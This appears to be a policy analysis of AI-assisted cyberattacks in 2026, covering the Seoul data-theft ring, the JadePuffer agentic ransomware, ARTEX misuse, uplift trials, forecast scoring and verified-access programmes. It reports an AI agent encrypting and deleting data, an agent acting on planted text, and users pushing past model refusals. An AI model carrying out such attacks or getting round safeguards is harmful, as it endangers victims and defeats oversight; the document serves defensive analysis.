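Cases like these make it hard to defend a profile that assumes only skilled or well-funded people can attack dozens of organisations. But an attacker can look less skilled than they are. In October, police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 organisations. According to *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), the 32-year-old alleged ringleader had studied arts and sport, had no formal background in computing, and said he had learned to hack from YouTube and blogs. He had also worked for about three years at a security company, carrying out practice attacks. *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (The Korea Times, 2026) also describes him as self-taught, but says he learned his skills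 in that job.

An analyst would call him a professional based on his work history but a novice based on his education. "Professional" is surely closer to the truth, so this isn't a case of AI turning a beginner into a hacker.

The case is better evidence that AI can increase the scale of an experienced attacker's work. The ringleader broke into about 30 organisations in the year before he adopted AI tools, or one every 12 days. Police say he then broke into 60 in 44 days, more than one a day. Comparing the same person before and after removes most differences in skill, although he may also have worked longer hours or chosen easier targets. His skill tier would have been the same in both periods, so it would not have predicted that his rate of break-ins would rise more than tenfold.

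### JadePuffer

Automation can also make it harder to identify who was behind an attack. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. The attacker, whom Sysdig named JadePuffer, got in through a known flaw in a program for building AI applications. The model collected passwords, reached a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

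Sysdig had good reasons to think an AI agent was at work. The code contained running explanations of its purpose, which people rarely write for commands they will use once. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem and issued a correction 31 seconds later. It produced more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short time.

Aaron Walton of the security company Expel is more sceptical. He points out that a person still directed the agent, and he thinks that person looked distinctly unskilled (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* also stresses that the operation needed a human.

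The main evidence of incompetence is that nobody saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. That would ruin the reputation that ransomware gangs depend on. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note belongs to a real wallet, but it also matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation. Sysdig couldn't tell whether the operator had chosen it or the model had reproduced it from its training data.

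The lost key could mean that the operator was a beginner, that the model made a mistake a competent operator didn't notice, or that the operator wanted to destroy the data and used the ransom note as cover. These explanations imply different skill levels and motives, and Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions, which might have shown which one was right. Offender profilers had trouble inferring a person's character even from crimes the person had committed alone, and in this case much of the behaviour was the model's.

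Rating JadePuffer as a beginner would have left defenders unprepared for its later tools. In a follow-up report, Sysdig described a program built to encrypt and wipe AI models, which it estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. The ransom demand gave the same contact address as before, and Sysdig concluded that the same operator had returned with much better tools. A copycat could have reused the address, but would have gained little by sending victims to someone else. The earlier skill rating was no longer much use, whether the operator had learned more, hired help or simply given an agent a better task.

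### One tool, several kinds of attacker

In the autumn of 2026, several very different attackers used the same advanced tool, although security analysts have often treated such tools as a sign of an advanced attacker. The tool, ARTEX, is an open-source program from China that uses AI agents to carry out practice break-ins. The alleged ringleader in Seoul used it from the end of August.

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported that an unidentified attacker used ARTEX against at least five South Korean lenders. CrowdStrike had the attacker's own session records, but even they didn't give a clear profile of the attacker. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker had asked an AI tool to write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher from a Chinese university, after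 first entering a birth date that would make the person 19. Nobody knows whether any of it was true, and the police hadn't determined whether they were looking for one person or a group. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably after money, but Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the records contained no specific plan for making any. The attacker could still have been after money, since a thief may steal data first and look for a buyer later.

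From October 17, CrowdStrike saw a third user, a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. It targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and defence companies. Accounts of its success differ. According to the headline of *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), the group compromised 140 targets in 11 days. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes extensive intrusions at two foreign ministries, a probable one at a third and another at an interior ministry.

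*China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported in December that US officials also believed someone had used ARTEX to break into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. In *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), an expert at the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, says China's hackers are often among the first to use new tools.

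GTG-1002 fits that description, but the known users of ARTEX don't. The first known user was an ordinary criminal in Seoul, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda use it. States may have used it earlier undetected. But a defender who expected new methods to pass from states to criminals, leaving time to prepare, would have had no such time here.

ARTEX's author withdrew the program on October 8, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that copies and a paid edition remained in use. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after the withdrawal. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) includes the FBI's list of technical fingerprints that can help defenders recognise the program. These fingerprints are of very little use in determining whether the person running it is a spy or a thief.

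### Who is missing from the records

Investigators learned about several of these attackers because the attackers were careless:

| Attacker | How investigators got the details |
|---|---|
| The French-speaking hacker | He left his orders and 10 GB of stolen data on an open server |
| The South Korean bank attacker | The attacker left session records in open folders |
| Vapor Panda | Its control server intermittently exposed its files |
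| The Seoul ring | Police arrested the suspects |

If beginners make such mistakes more often, they will be overrepresented among known cases. Suppose that 300 unskilled and 700 skilled attackers use AI, and that 20 per cent of the unskilled and 2 per cent of the skilled leave a server open. Investigators would find 60 unskilled attackers and 14 skilled ones. Unskilled people would make up about four fifths of the known cases but only 30 per cent of the attackers. Vapor Panda's mistake shows that professional groups can be careless too, but nobody knows how often.

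JadePuffer may reflect a different kind of selection. Clark mentions that the agent acted on text someone had planted on its target, so the first machine may have been a decoy. Decoys mostly catch attackers who search widely for neglected systems, rather than those who have chosen a particular victim.

An AI company sees requests and answers, and often the commands its model runs, but it usually can't see who is typing or what happens to the victim afterwards. It may also see only part of an attack. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek to plan their attacks and Claude Code to carry them out. Anthropic might have seen only the commands and DeepSeek only the plan, so each could have underestimated how dangerous the group was. Resellers can also hide a user's identity. The South Korean bank attacker probably reached DeepSeek through one,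 in which case DeepSeek may have had a record of the reseller's account but not of the attacker's.

A study like Anthropic's can't include the conversations of people who run open-weight models themselves, so their misuse can go completely unseen. Some people rent access to these models instead, which leaves traces. Google found that APT28, a Russian state group, had used malware in Ukraine that sent requests to an open-weight model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. But the group had probably stolen the credentials it used, so the website's records might have pointed to an innocent customer.

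Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small, locally run models achieved competitive results at hacking. As these models improve, cautious attackers have less reason to accept a commercial company's monitoring. Those with the skill to run their own model can leave first, which would make the remaining accounts look less skilled even if attackers as a whole had not changed. Company records could also overrepresent ambitious attackers, who may want the strongest model available and accept the risk of getting caught. GTG-1002, for example, used Claude despite the monitoring.

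A company could estimate how much misuse it misses by checking cases that others discover. If police seized the computers of 40 attackers who had used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned ten of them, its detection rate for that group would be 25 per cent. The rate for all attackers would probably be lower, since people careless enough for the police to catch are also easier for Anthropic to notice. But even a rough figure, broken down by skill and type of actor, would show which kinds of people are most likely to be missing from the company's records.

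## Have predictions about whom AI would help come true?

The most detailed official forecast of which attackers AI would help came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rated how much three kinds of attacker would gain over the next two years:

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, organised criminals, companies selling to states | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
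|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from a low base) |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from a low base) |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On NCSC's scale, "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift", so NCSC expected the least skilled attackers to gain most in finding and deceiving victims, and nothing in moving around a network they had broken into. It thought only attackers with expertise, money and good training data would be able to use AI in more sophisticated ways.

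In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that AI hacking tools would spread to more states and criminals. It also described fully automated, advanced attacks as unlikely "to 2027" and predicted that skilled people would have to stay involved.

Some older predictions come from *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It warned of criminals training machines to hack or phish as well as people do, and of AI that is worse than people but can work on a much larger scale.

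The table compares these predictions with events up to December 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome so far | Source for the outcome | Does the wording allow a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: criminals will train machines to phish or hack at human level | Criminals use AI for both, but in the best-documented cases companies had trained the models | Google Threat Intelligence Group; Faisal | Partly; no deadline or measure of human performance |
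| 2018: AI worse than people will matter because of its scale | An experienced hacker in Seoul went from one break-in every 12 days to more than one a day | South Korean police | Only on direction |
| 2024: less skilled attackers will gain most in deception | Almost every notable AI tool advertised to criminals offered help with phishing | Google Threat Intelligence Group | No; someone would have to measure each group's gain |
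| 2024: less skilled attackers will gain nothing in lateral movement | 54 of 832 banned accounts used Claude for this, with no breakdown by skill | Guru and colleagues | Yes; one clear case before the deadline would refute it |
| 2024: sophisticated uses will need expertise, money and good training data | A Chinese state-sponsored group automated much of an espionage campaign with a commercial model | Anthropic | Partly; "sophisticated" has no definition |
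| 2025: AI tools will spread to more states and criminals | A criminal ring and a China-linked espionage group both used ARTEX | South Korean police; CrowdStrike | Only on direction |
| 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely "to 2027" | OpenAI's Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance, but people directed the known attacks | OpenAI; Expel | Mostly; it has a probability and a date, but "advanced" is vague |

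NCSC was mostly right about the direction of change, and right that a well-resourced state would be among the first to carry out a sophisticated attack with AI. Its main mistake was calling good training data crucial for such attackers in its 2024 assessment. The Chinese group used Anthropic's coding tool, which already had the data and much of the expertise built in and was available to other customers too. Within months of the two-year deadline, a beginner had used AI agents to break into 14 companies.

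NCSC's descriptions of the attackers have therefore held up better than its expectations of the technology. Those expectations matter because a forecast of who will benefit from AI can't be much better than the forecast of AI it depends on. The 2024 assessment assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", and the 2025 one warned that technical surprise was likely. Something close to a breakthrough has since happened. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, credits Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 with "a step-change in cyber capabilities".

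### Do novices gain most in biology?

Many safety policies give special attention to novices, on the assumption that experts already know most of what a model could tell them. Researchers can test this assumption with an uplift trial, in which they compare the results of a group given AI with those of a group without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

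Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI may have helped a little. People who had it got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

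So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

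Subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, had expected 27 per cent of the trial's novices with AI to finish, and 12 per cent of those without. That would have been about 21 people with AI and nine without, but only four with AI and five without finished. The forecasters overestimated both groups, especially the one with AI.

They may have been less wrong about the relative benefit. They expected AI to make people 2.25 times as likely to finish, which is within the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. But the 15-percentage-point gain they predicted is clearly too large, since the results are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about seven points.

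A second trial, by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and academic partners, seems to contradict the first. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, so novices with AI were about three and a half times as likely to be right. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

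On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so many novices probably added little or rejected good answers. On one task AI gave no advantage, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper and didn't have to find it. That result is less reliable because something was accidentally left out of the instructions.

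Both trials can be right because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Suppose a novice finds the right method 20 per cent of the time without AI and 60 per cent with it, and has a 10 per cent chance of carrying it out successfully either way. AI then triples the overall chance of success, from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. But with 77 novices in each group, researchers would expect only one or two to finish without AI and about five with it, so they could easily find no significant difference.

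Practical skill is only part of the explanation. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials, which is a failure of knowledge. Many participants may also have used AI poorly. Forty per cent of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. By contrast, some participants in the Scale AI trial had experience testing language models.

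The people called "novices" also differ between studies. Half of Hong's participants were in biological fields and another third in other sciences or engineering, so some might count as medium-skilled under Microsoft's policy. Ten of the 57 people in the Scale AI trial came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the rest had technical backgrounds and could program.

Neither trial measured intent, so neither can show how many people would attempt an attack. The results also don't show what newer models can do. Zhang reports that in February 2026, the month Hong and colleagues published their results, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A trial with undergraduates could not have settled that question, because it concerns state programs as well as a newer model.

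### Novices and experts at computer tasks

A trial can show that novices gain most only if it also includes experts. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decompiling the Synergy* for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each, with AI help on one chosen at random. Two researchers scored each participant's written explanation out of eight and divided the score by the time taken.

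With AI, novices' scores per minute rose by about 98 per cent, to a level not significantly different from the experts'. The experts barely improved. This is the clearest evidence for the assumption behind the safety policies, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Basque and colleagues calculate it from a rise in the novices' average from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute. Elsewhere they give the novices' average without AI as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. Up to three of the eight points were for naming well-known algorithms, which the models recognised more accurately than people did. The models dated from 2024, and understanding a program is only one part of attacking it.

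Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested whole attacks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial for the RAND Corporation commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. The 157 participants were either novices or had some technical background. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

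These results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published less than a month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and intervened mainly when a process got stuck. This wasn't a new trial with novices, and the simulated systems had no defenders. But if anyone who can install the program can complete these challenges, the user's technical background hardly matters.

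Skill still mattered in a harder test. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 penetration testers in 20 pairs matched by experience. One tester in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The testers had eight hours to attack a simulated company network, and they had to break into its outer part before they could reach most of it. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI found weaknesses in the inner network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

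The same AI working alone never reached the inner network, although it scored 76 points for the weaknesses it found, compared with an average of about 27 for the unaided testers. It spent its time on a website that gave no route further in. One tester's AI stalled on the same site until the tester told it to try another program, which gave access to the inner network. This is only weak support for NCSC's prediction that skilled people would have to stay involved, because Yu and colleagues ran the AI alone only once, with a model that was not among the strongest available.

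The trial also counts against the idea that novices always gain most. The testers' success rate rose by 50 percentage points and more than quadrupled. In the Scale AI trial, novices' accuracy rose by about 12 points and more than tripled, so the testers gained more on both measures. The tasks and models were too different for a fair comparison, and Yu and colleagues did not report results by level of experience. But their participants all had practical experience of penetration testing and still gained a lot.

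A hacking competition gave a similar result. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in other ways.

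These studies suggest that novices gain most when the hard part is recognising or explaining something, because the model can do that for them. Experienced people may gain more when the model offers many possible next steps and someone has to choose among them. This explanation is tentative and may stop holding if models also get better at choosing, but it fits the weak link between skill and risk among the accounts Anthropic banned. A developer that tests only novices could miss larger gains among experienced people.

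### Why so few forecasts can be scored

NCSC was unusually careful with its probability words. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 per cent, and "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent. Even so, a single event can't show that a 30 per cent forecast was wrong. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 if a fully automated, advanced attack happens before the deadline, and a good score of 0.09 if none happens.

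The predicted events are often vaguer than the probabilities attached to them. NCSC called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, but it gave no starting figure, so even the smallest increase would count. It also said that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks could become more common for other reasons, and the total would not show which kind of attacker AI had helped. In a later press release, NCSC said that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. This repeats the forecast almost word for word, so it is weak evidence that the forecast came true.

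The 2024 NCSC assessment also contradicts itself. Its table predicts a moderate uplift in malware and exploits for less skilled attackers, but its text says any such gain is highly likely to be restricted to attackers who are already capable. One of these predictions would therefore match the outcome whether or not less skilled attackers gained.

Unclear deadlines also make the predictions harder to check. The assessment refers in different places to the next two years, the next eighteen months and the period "to 2025", which could mean the start or the end of that year. "To 2027" is ambiguous in the same way, so the forecast about fully automated attacks could expire at the end of 2026 or the end of 2027.

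Safeguards can make even a precise forecast hard to judge. Suppose an analyst predicts 40 AI-assisted attacks by novices in a year. The developer then adds a filter, and only ten attacks happen. The filter may have prevented 30, or the forecast may have been four times too high. If the developer's records show 300 blocked conversations, the answer depends on how many of them would have led to an attack:

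| Blocked conversations that would have led to an attack | Attacks prevented | Total without the filter | Verdict on the forecast of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 40 | Exactly right |
| 1 in 30 | 10 | 20 | Twice too high |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 13 | Three times too high |

Nobody can observe that share directly, but a developer could estimate it by comparing attacks before and after introducing the filter, or by looking at similar models without one. Some blocked users will have switched to another model and attacked anyway, and the calculation would count them twice.

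Without an estimate of this kind, forecasters could explain away any failed warning by crediting the safeguards. In the trials, the safeguards of 2025 seem to have slowed people down more than they stopped them. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three follow-up messages. In the Scale AI trial, about 90 per cent of participants gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, although some may have had difficulty without reporting it. Safeguards can't explain the error of forecasters who expected 27 per cent of Hong's novices to succeed, because the models in that trial had no safety filters.

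Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to score because there are almost no events to count. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 10 per cent. The chance of three years without an attack is 97 per cent on the first estimate and 73 per cent on the second, so three such years favour the first estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. Even if the risk never changed, it would take more than 30 years without an attack to favour the first estimate by 20 to 1.

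## When should defenders start from the actor, and when from behaviour or capability?

A developer has to choose most safeguards before releasing a model, and so before finding out whether a forecast about attackers was right. The developer can base those safeguards on who is likely to misuse the model or on what anyone could do with it. Once people are using the model, the developer can also base safeguards on what they do.

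The choice is hardest for an ability that attackers and defenders both want, such as finding software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos worked from flaws that software makers had already repaired. Mythos turned eight of 18 security repairs for the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. It built eight more from 21 flaws in the core of an operating system, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Many companies take much longer than that to install a repair because they have to test it first.

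### Three plans for one model

With an actor-based plan, the developer lists likely users, such as a teenager, a ransomware gang and a state, then estimates what each can already do and tests what the model would add. The plan fails if the list leaves somebody out, or if the model lets the teenager do what only the gang could do before.

With a capability-based plan, the developer prepares for what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit in six hours, companies need to install patches faster, whoever the attacker is. This plan depends on testers finding everything the model can do, and a better prompt or an extra tool can reveal abilities they missed. It can also lead the developer to withhold the model from people who would use it to fix flaws.

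A developer with a behaviour-based plan watches what users ask for and what the model does for them. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as those for ransomware, and directs riskier requests that could be either attack or defence to a programme for verified professionals. Their study of banned accounts supports watching behaviour, since what people did with Claude was a better guide to risk than how skilled they were. But a request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief.

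| Starting point | Decisions before release | Decisions after release |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whom to recruit for tests; which likely victims to warn | Which groups to investigate; how to respond to a state or a gang |
| Capability | Whether to release the model; how much time to give software makers for repairs | Whether a new tool or technique has made the model more dangerous |
| Behaviour | Few, apart from designing the monitoring | Which requests to block; which accounts to ban |

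### The PPOu framework

Goldstein and Sastry combine the three approaches in their PPOu framework, named after its stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. An analyst starts by choosing a misuse to examine, so the framework doesn't help with one the analyst hasn't thought of, such as using an AI system to imitate voices and break into air traffic radio.

At the plausibility stage, testers check whether the model can do the harmful task even once. They act as attackers and may retrain the model or connect it to other software. If the model still fails, they can be more confident that it lacks the ability. If it nearly succeeds, Goldstein and Sastry suggest treating the misuse as plausible, because later improvements could close the gap.

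At the performance stage, researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply the model does the task, compared with the alternatives. For finding software flaws, the alternatives include fuzzers (programs that generate inputs automatically until something breaks), and an expert or a large team with such tools. Suppose each attempt by the model costs $50 and one in 40 finds a usable flaw, so a flaw costs $2,000 on average. A gang that can buy one elsewhere for $1,500 has little reason to use the model. A state might still use it, because a seller could offer the same flaw to others. So the same measurements imply different levels of misuse by different actors.

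At the observed use stage, investigators look at what people do with the model, who they are and how often they do it. They might find terrorists asking about the timing and location of an attack when analysts had expected requests for new chemical weapons. A filter for chemistry questions would miss the questions about timing and location. Investigators might instead find that the people asking about chemistry work for a state with few chemists, in which case diplomatic pressure might help.

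The framework therefore leaves much of the uncertainty about actors unresolved until there is evidence of real misuse. This is partly unavoidable, since researchers can't ethically give a new model to a propaganda agency to see what happens, and can only imitate one. In an experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI's letters only slightly less often. This shows that someone could use AI to fake public opinion, but it doesn't show whether anyone will.

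Even a complete record of misuse couldn't show whether people who ignored one model will adopt the next. Goldstein and Sastry suggest using expert forecasts to fill that gap, but they cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, and in most of those papers fewer than half the forecasts were right. The framework also has no rule for turning the three stages into a probability, so two analysts could agree on every finding and still disagree about how likely the misuse is. The framework is most useful for showing which kind of evidence is missing.

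### Predicting exploitation without naming an attacker

Defenders can make some predictions without profiling an actor. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each publicly listed software flaw, the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. A machine learning model updates the scores every day, using information such as each flaw's age, who made the software and whether anyone has published an exploit.

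Many companies instead choose which flaws to repair by severity, using a scale from 0 to 10 called CVSS. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company that develops the EPSS model, reports that repairing every flaw with a severity of 7 or higher meant repairing about 121,000 of 239,000, and covered three quarters of those that attackers exploited in the next 30 days. With EPSS, companies could cover roughly the same share by repairing about 14,000. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, using a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

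These are the developer's own figures. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested version 4 independently in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after its publication and used each method to select 5 per cent of the flaws. They then counted how many of these the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws over the next 180 days.

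| Flaws published | Number each method could choose | Later added by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Choosing at random would have caught about two of the 40, so EPSS did far better than chance in 2025, and clearly better than severity. The result for early 2026 is too close to call because there were only 11 cases, and so many flaws had a severity of exactly 9.8 that CVSS alone couldn't determine which ones to list. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by publication date, but with a different rule CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five.

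EPSS still missed most of the flaws that later entered CISA's catalogue. In 2025, only about one in 120 of the flaws it picked were later listed, although attackers may have exploited others. Timing is a bigger problem, because CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by the 30th day after publication, 70 of them within the first week, and the test left these out. A defender who waited a month for a better score would have been too late for those 92, compared with the 40 flaws in the test. Early scores will matter more as AI shortens the time needed to build an exploit, but *FORGE* (2026) cites research by Parla showing that scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter the catalogue.

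Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, add that EPSS scores flaws attackers have already exploited too low, because the model excludes past exploitation by design. They advise against using EPSS alone. Anthropic advises companies to repair everything in CISA's catalogue first, then everything above a chosen EPSS score (quoted in Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*). This approach avoids the worst of the problem.

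The scores also don't account for a company's own protections or the damage an attack would do, as Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. A score of 40 per cent means a 40 per cent chance that someone, somewhere in the world, will exploit the flaw. A flaw scored at 2 per cent in a bank's payment system may therefore deserve attention sooner than one scored at 40 per cent on a spare test computer.

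EPSS doesn't need actor profiles because its developers see attackers exploit about 12,000 different flaws a month, so they soon learn which kinds attract attacks. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted weapons. Even in computer security, a foreign ministry can't use EPSS to find out whether it interests a particular espionage group.

### Access by verified role

Another way to avoid guessing at motives is to check people's jobs. Hackers have told chatbots that they were students or competition participants, and a developer that relies on such claims will believe some of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on hacking for people who can prove a legitimate role. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

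| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking flaws | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Authorised break-ins, building exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authorised work on those systems and the most severe techniques | 25 |

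Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their security work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. Anthropic prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak Trusted Access. Individuals and organisations can apply for its Blue tier, which covers defensive work, but normally only organisations can get the Red tier for advanced testing. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users.

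The two companies initially differed more in how widely they offered access. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its own programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Verifying users who request extra access avoids much of the false positive problem that comes with screening millions of users for a few attackers. Most people never need the extra access, and those who do have a reason to supply evidence. A mistaken refusal still harms a researcher by denying them a tool, but it doesn't mark them as a possible criminal.

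Neither company's programme page gives the number of legitimate applicants refused or of approved users who later misused a model, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. Anthropic does warn that its safeguards may still block permitted work after approval. OpenAI acknowledged a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again. Its notice doesn't describe the error or give the number of people affected.

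A genuine job also doesn't guarantee good intentions. The alleged ringleader of the Seoul data thefts, a former security company employee, might have qualified for this kind of access through his employer. Restricting a model to selected organisations didn't keep everyone else out, either. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group guessed the web address of Mythos Preview and gained access on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

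Verified accounts are attractive to thieves because their safeguards are weaker. If 10,000 people had such accounts and one in 1,000 lost control of theirs each year, criminals would get ten accounts a year. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to register at least one physical security key and to sign in with a physical key or another approved method. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods in every tier from December 15. These rules don't prevent misuse by a dishonest employee, so both companies still have to monitor what verified users do. For this reason, Anthropic normally requires verified users to let it retain their data.

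The main fairness objection is that established firms can most easily prove a legitimate role. Anthropic will consider a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. A talented volunteer who looks for flaws in free software can't apply for that tier. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't explain or overturn a failed verification. An independent appeal would help, as would accepting a record of responsibly reported flaws in place of company paperwork. Excluding legitimate defenders does more harm if attackers can get comparable tools elsewhere, and Axios reports that some open-source models already find flaws about as well as Mythos.

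### Where the actor still matters

The best argument for keeping actor profiles is that the same capability calls for different safeguards depending on who has it. An identity check may be enough to stop a teenager, but a state can steal a verified account, recruit someone who has one, or train its own model. Fixing software flaws early protects against both, but it takes time and money that a developer could spend on identity checks. A developer can't decide which safeguard should come first just from knowing that a model can write an exploit in six hours.

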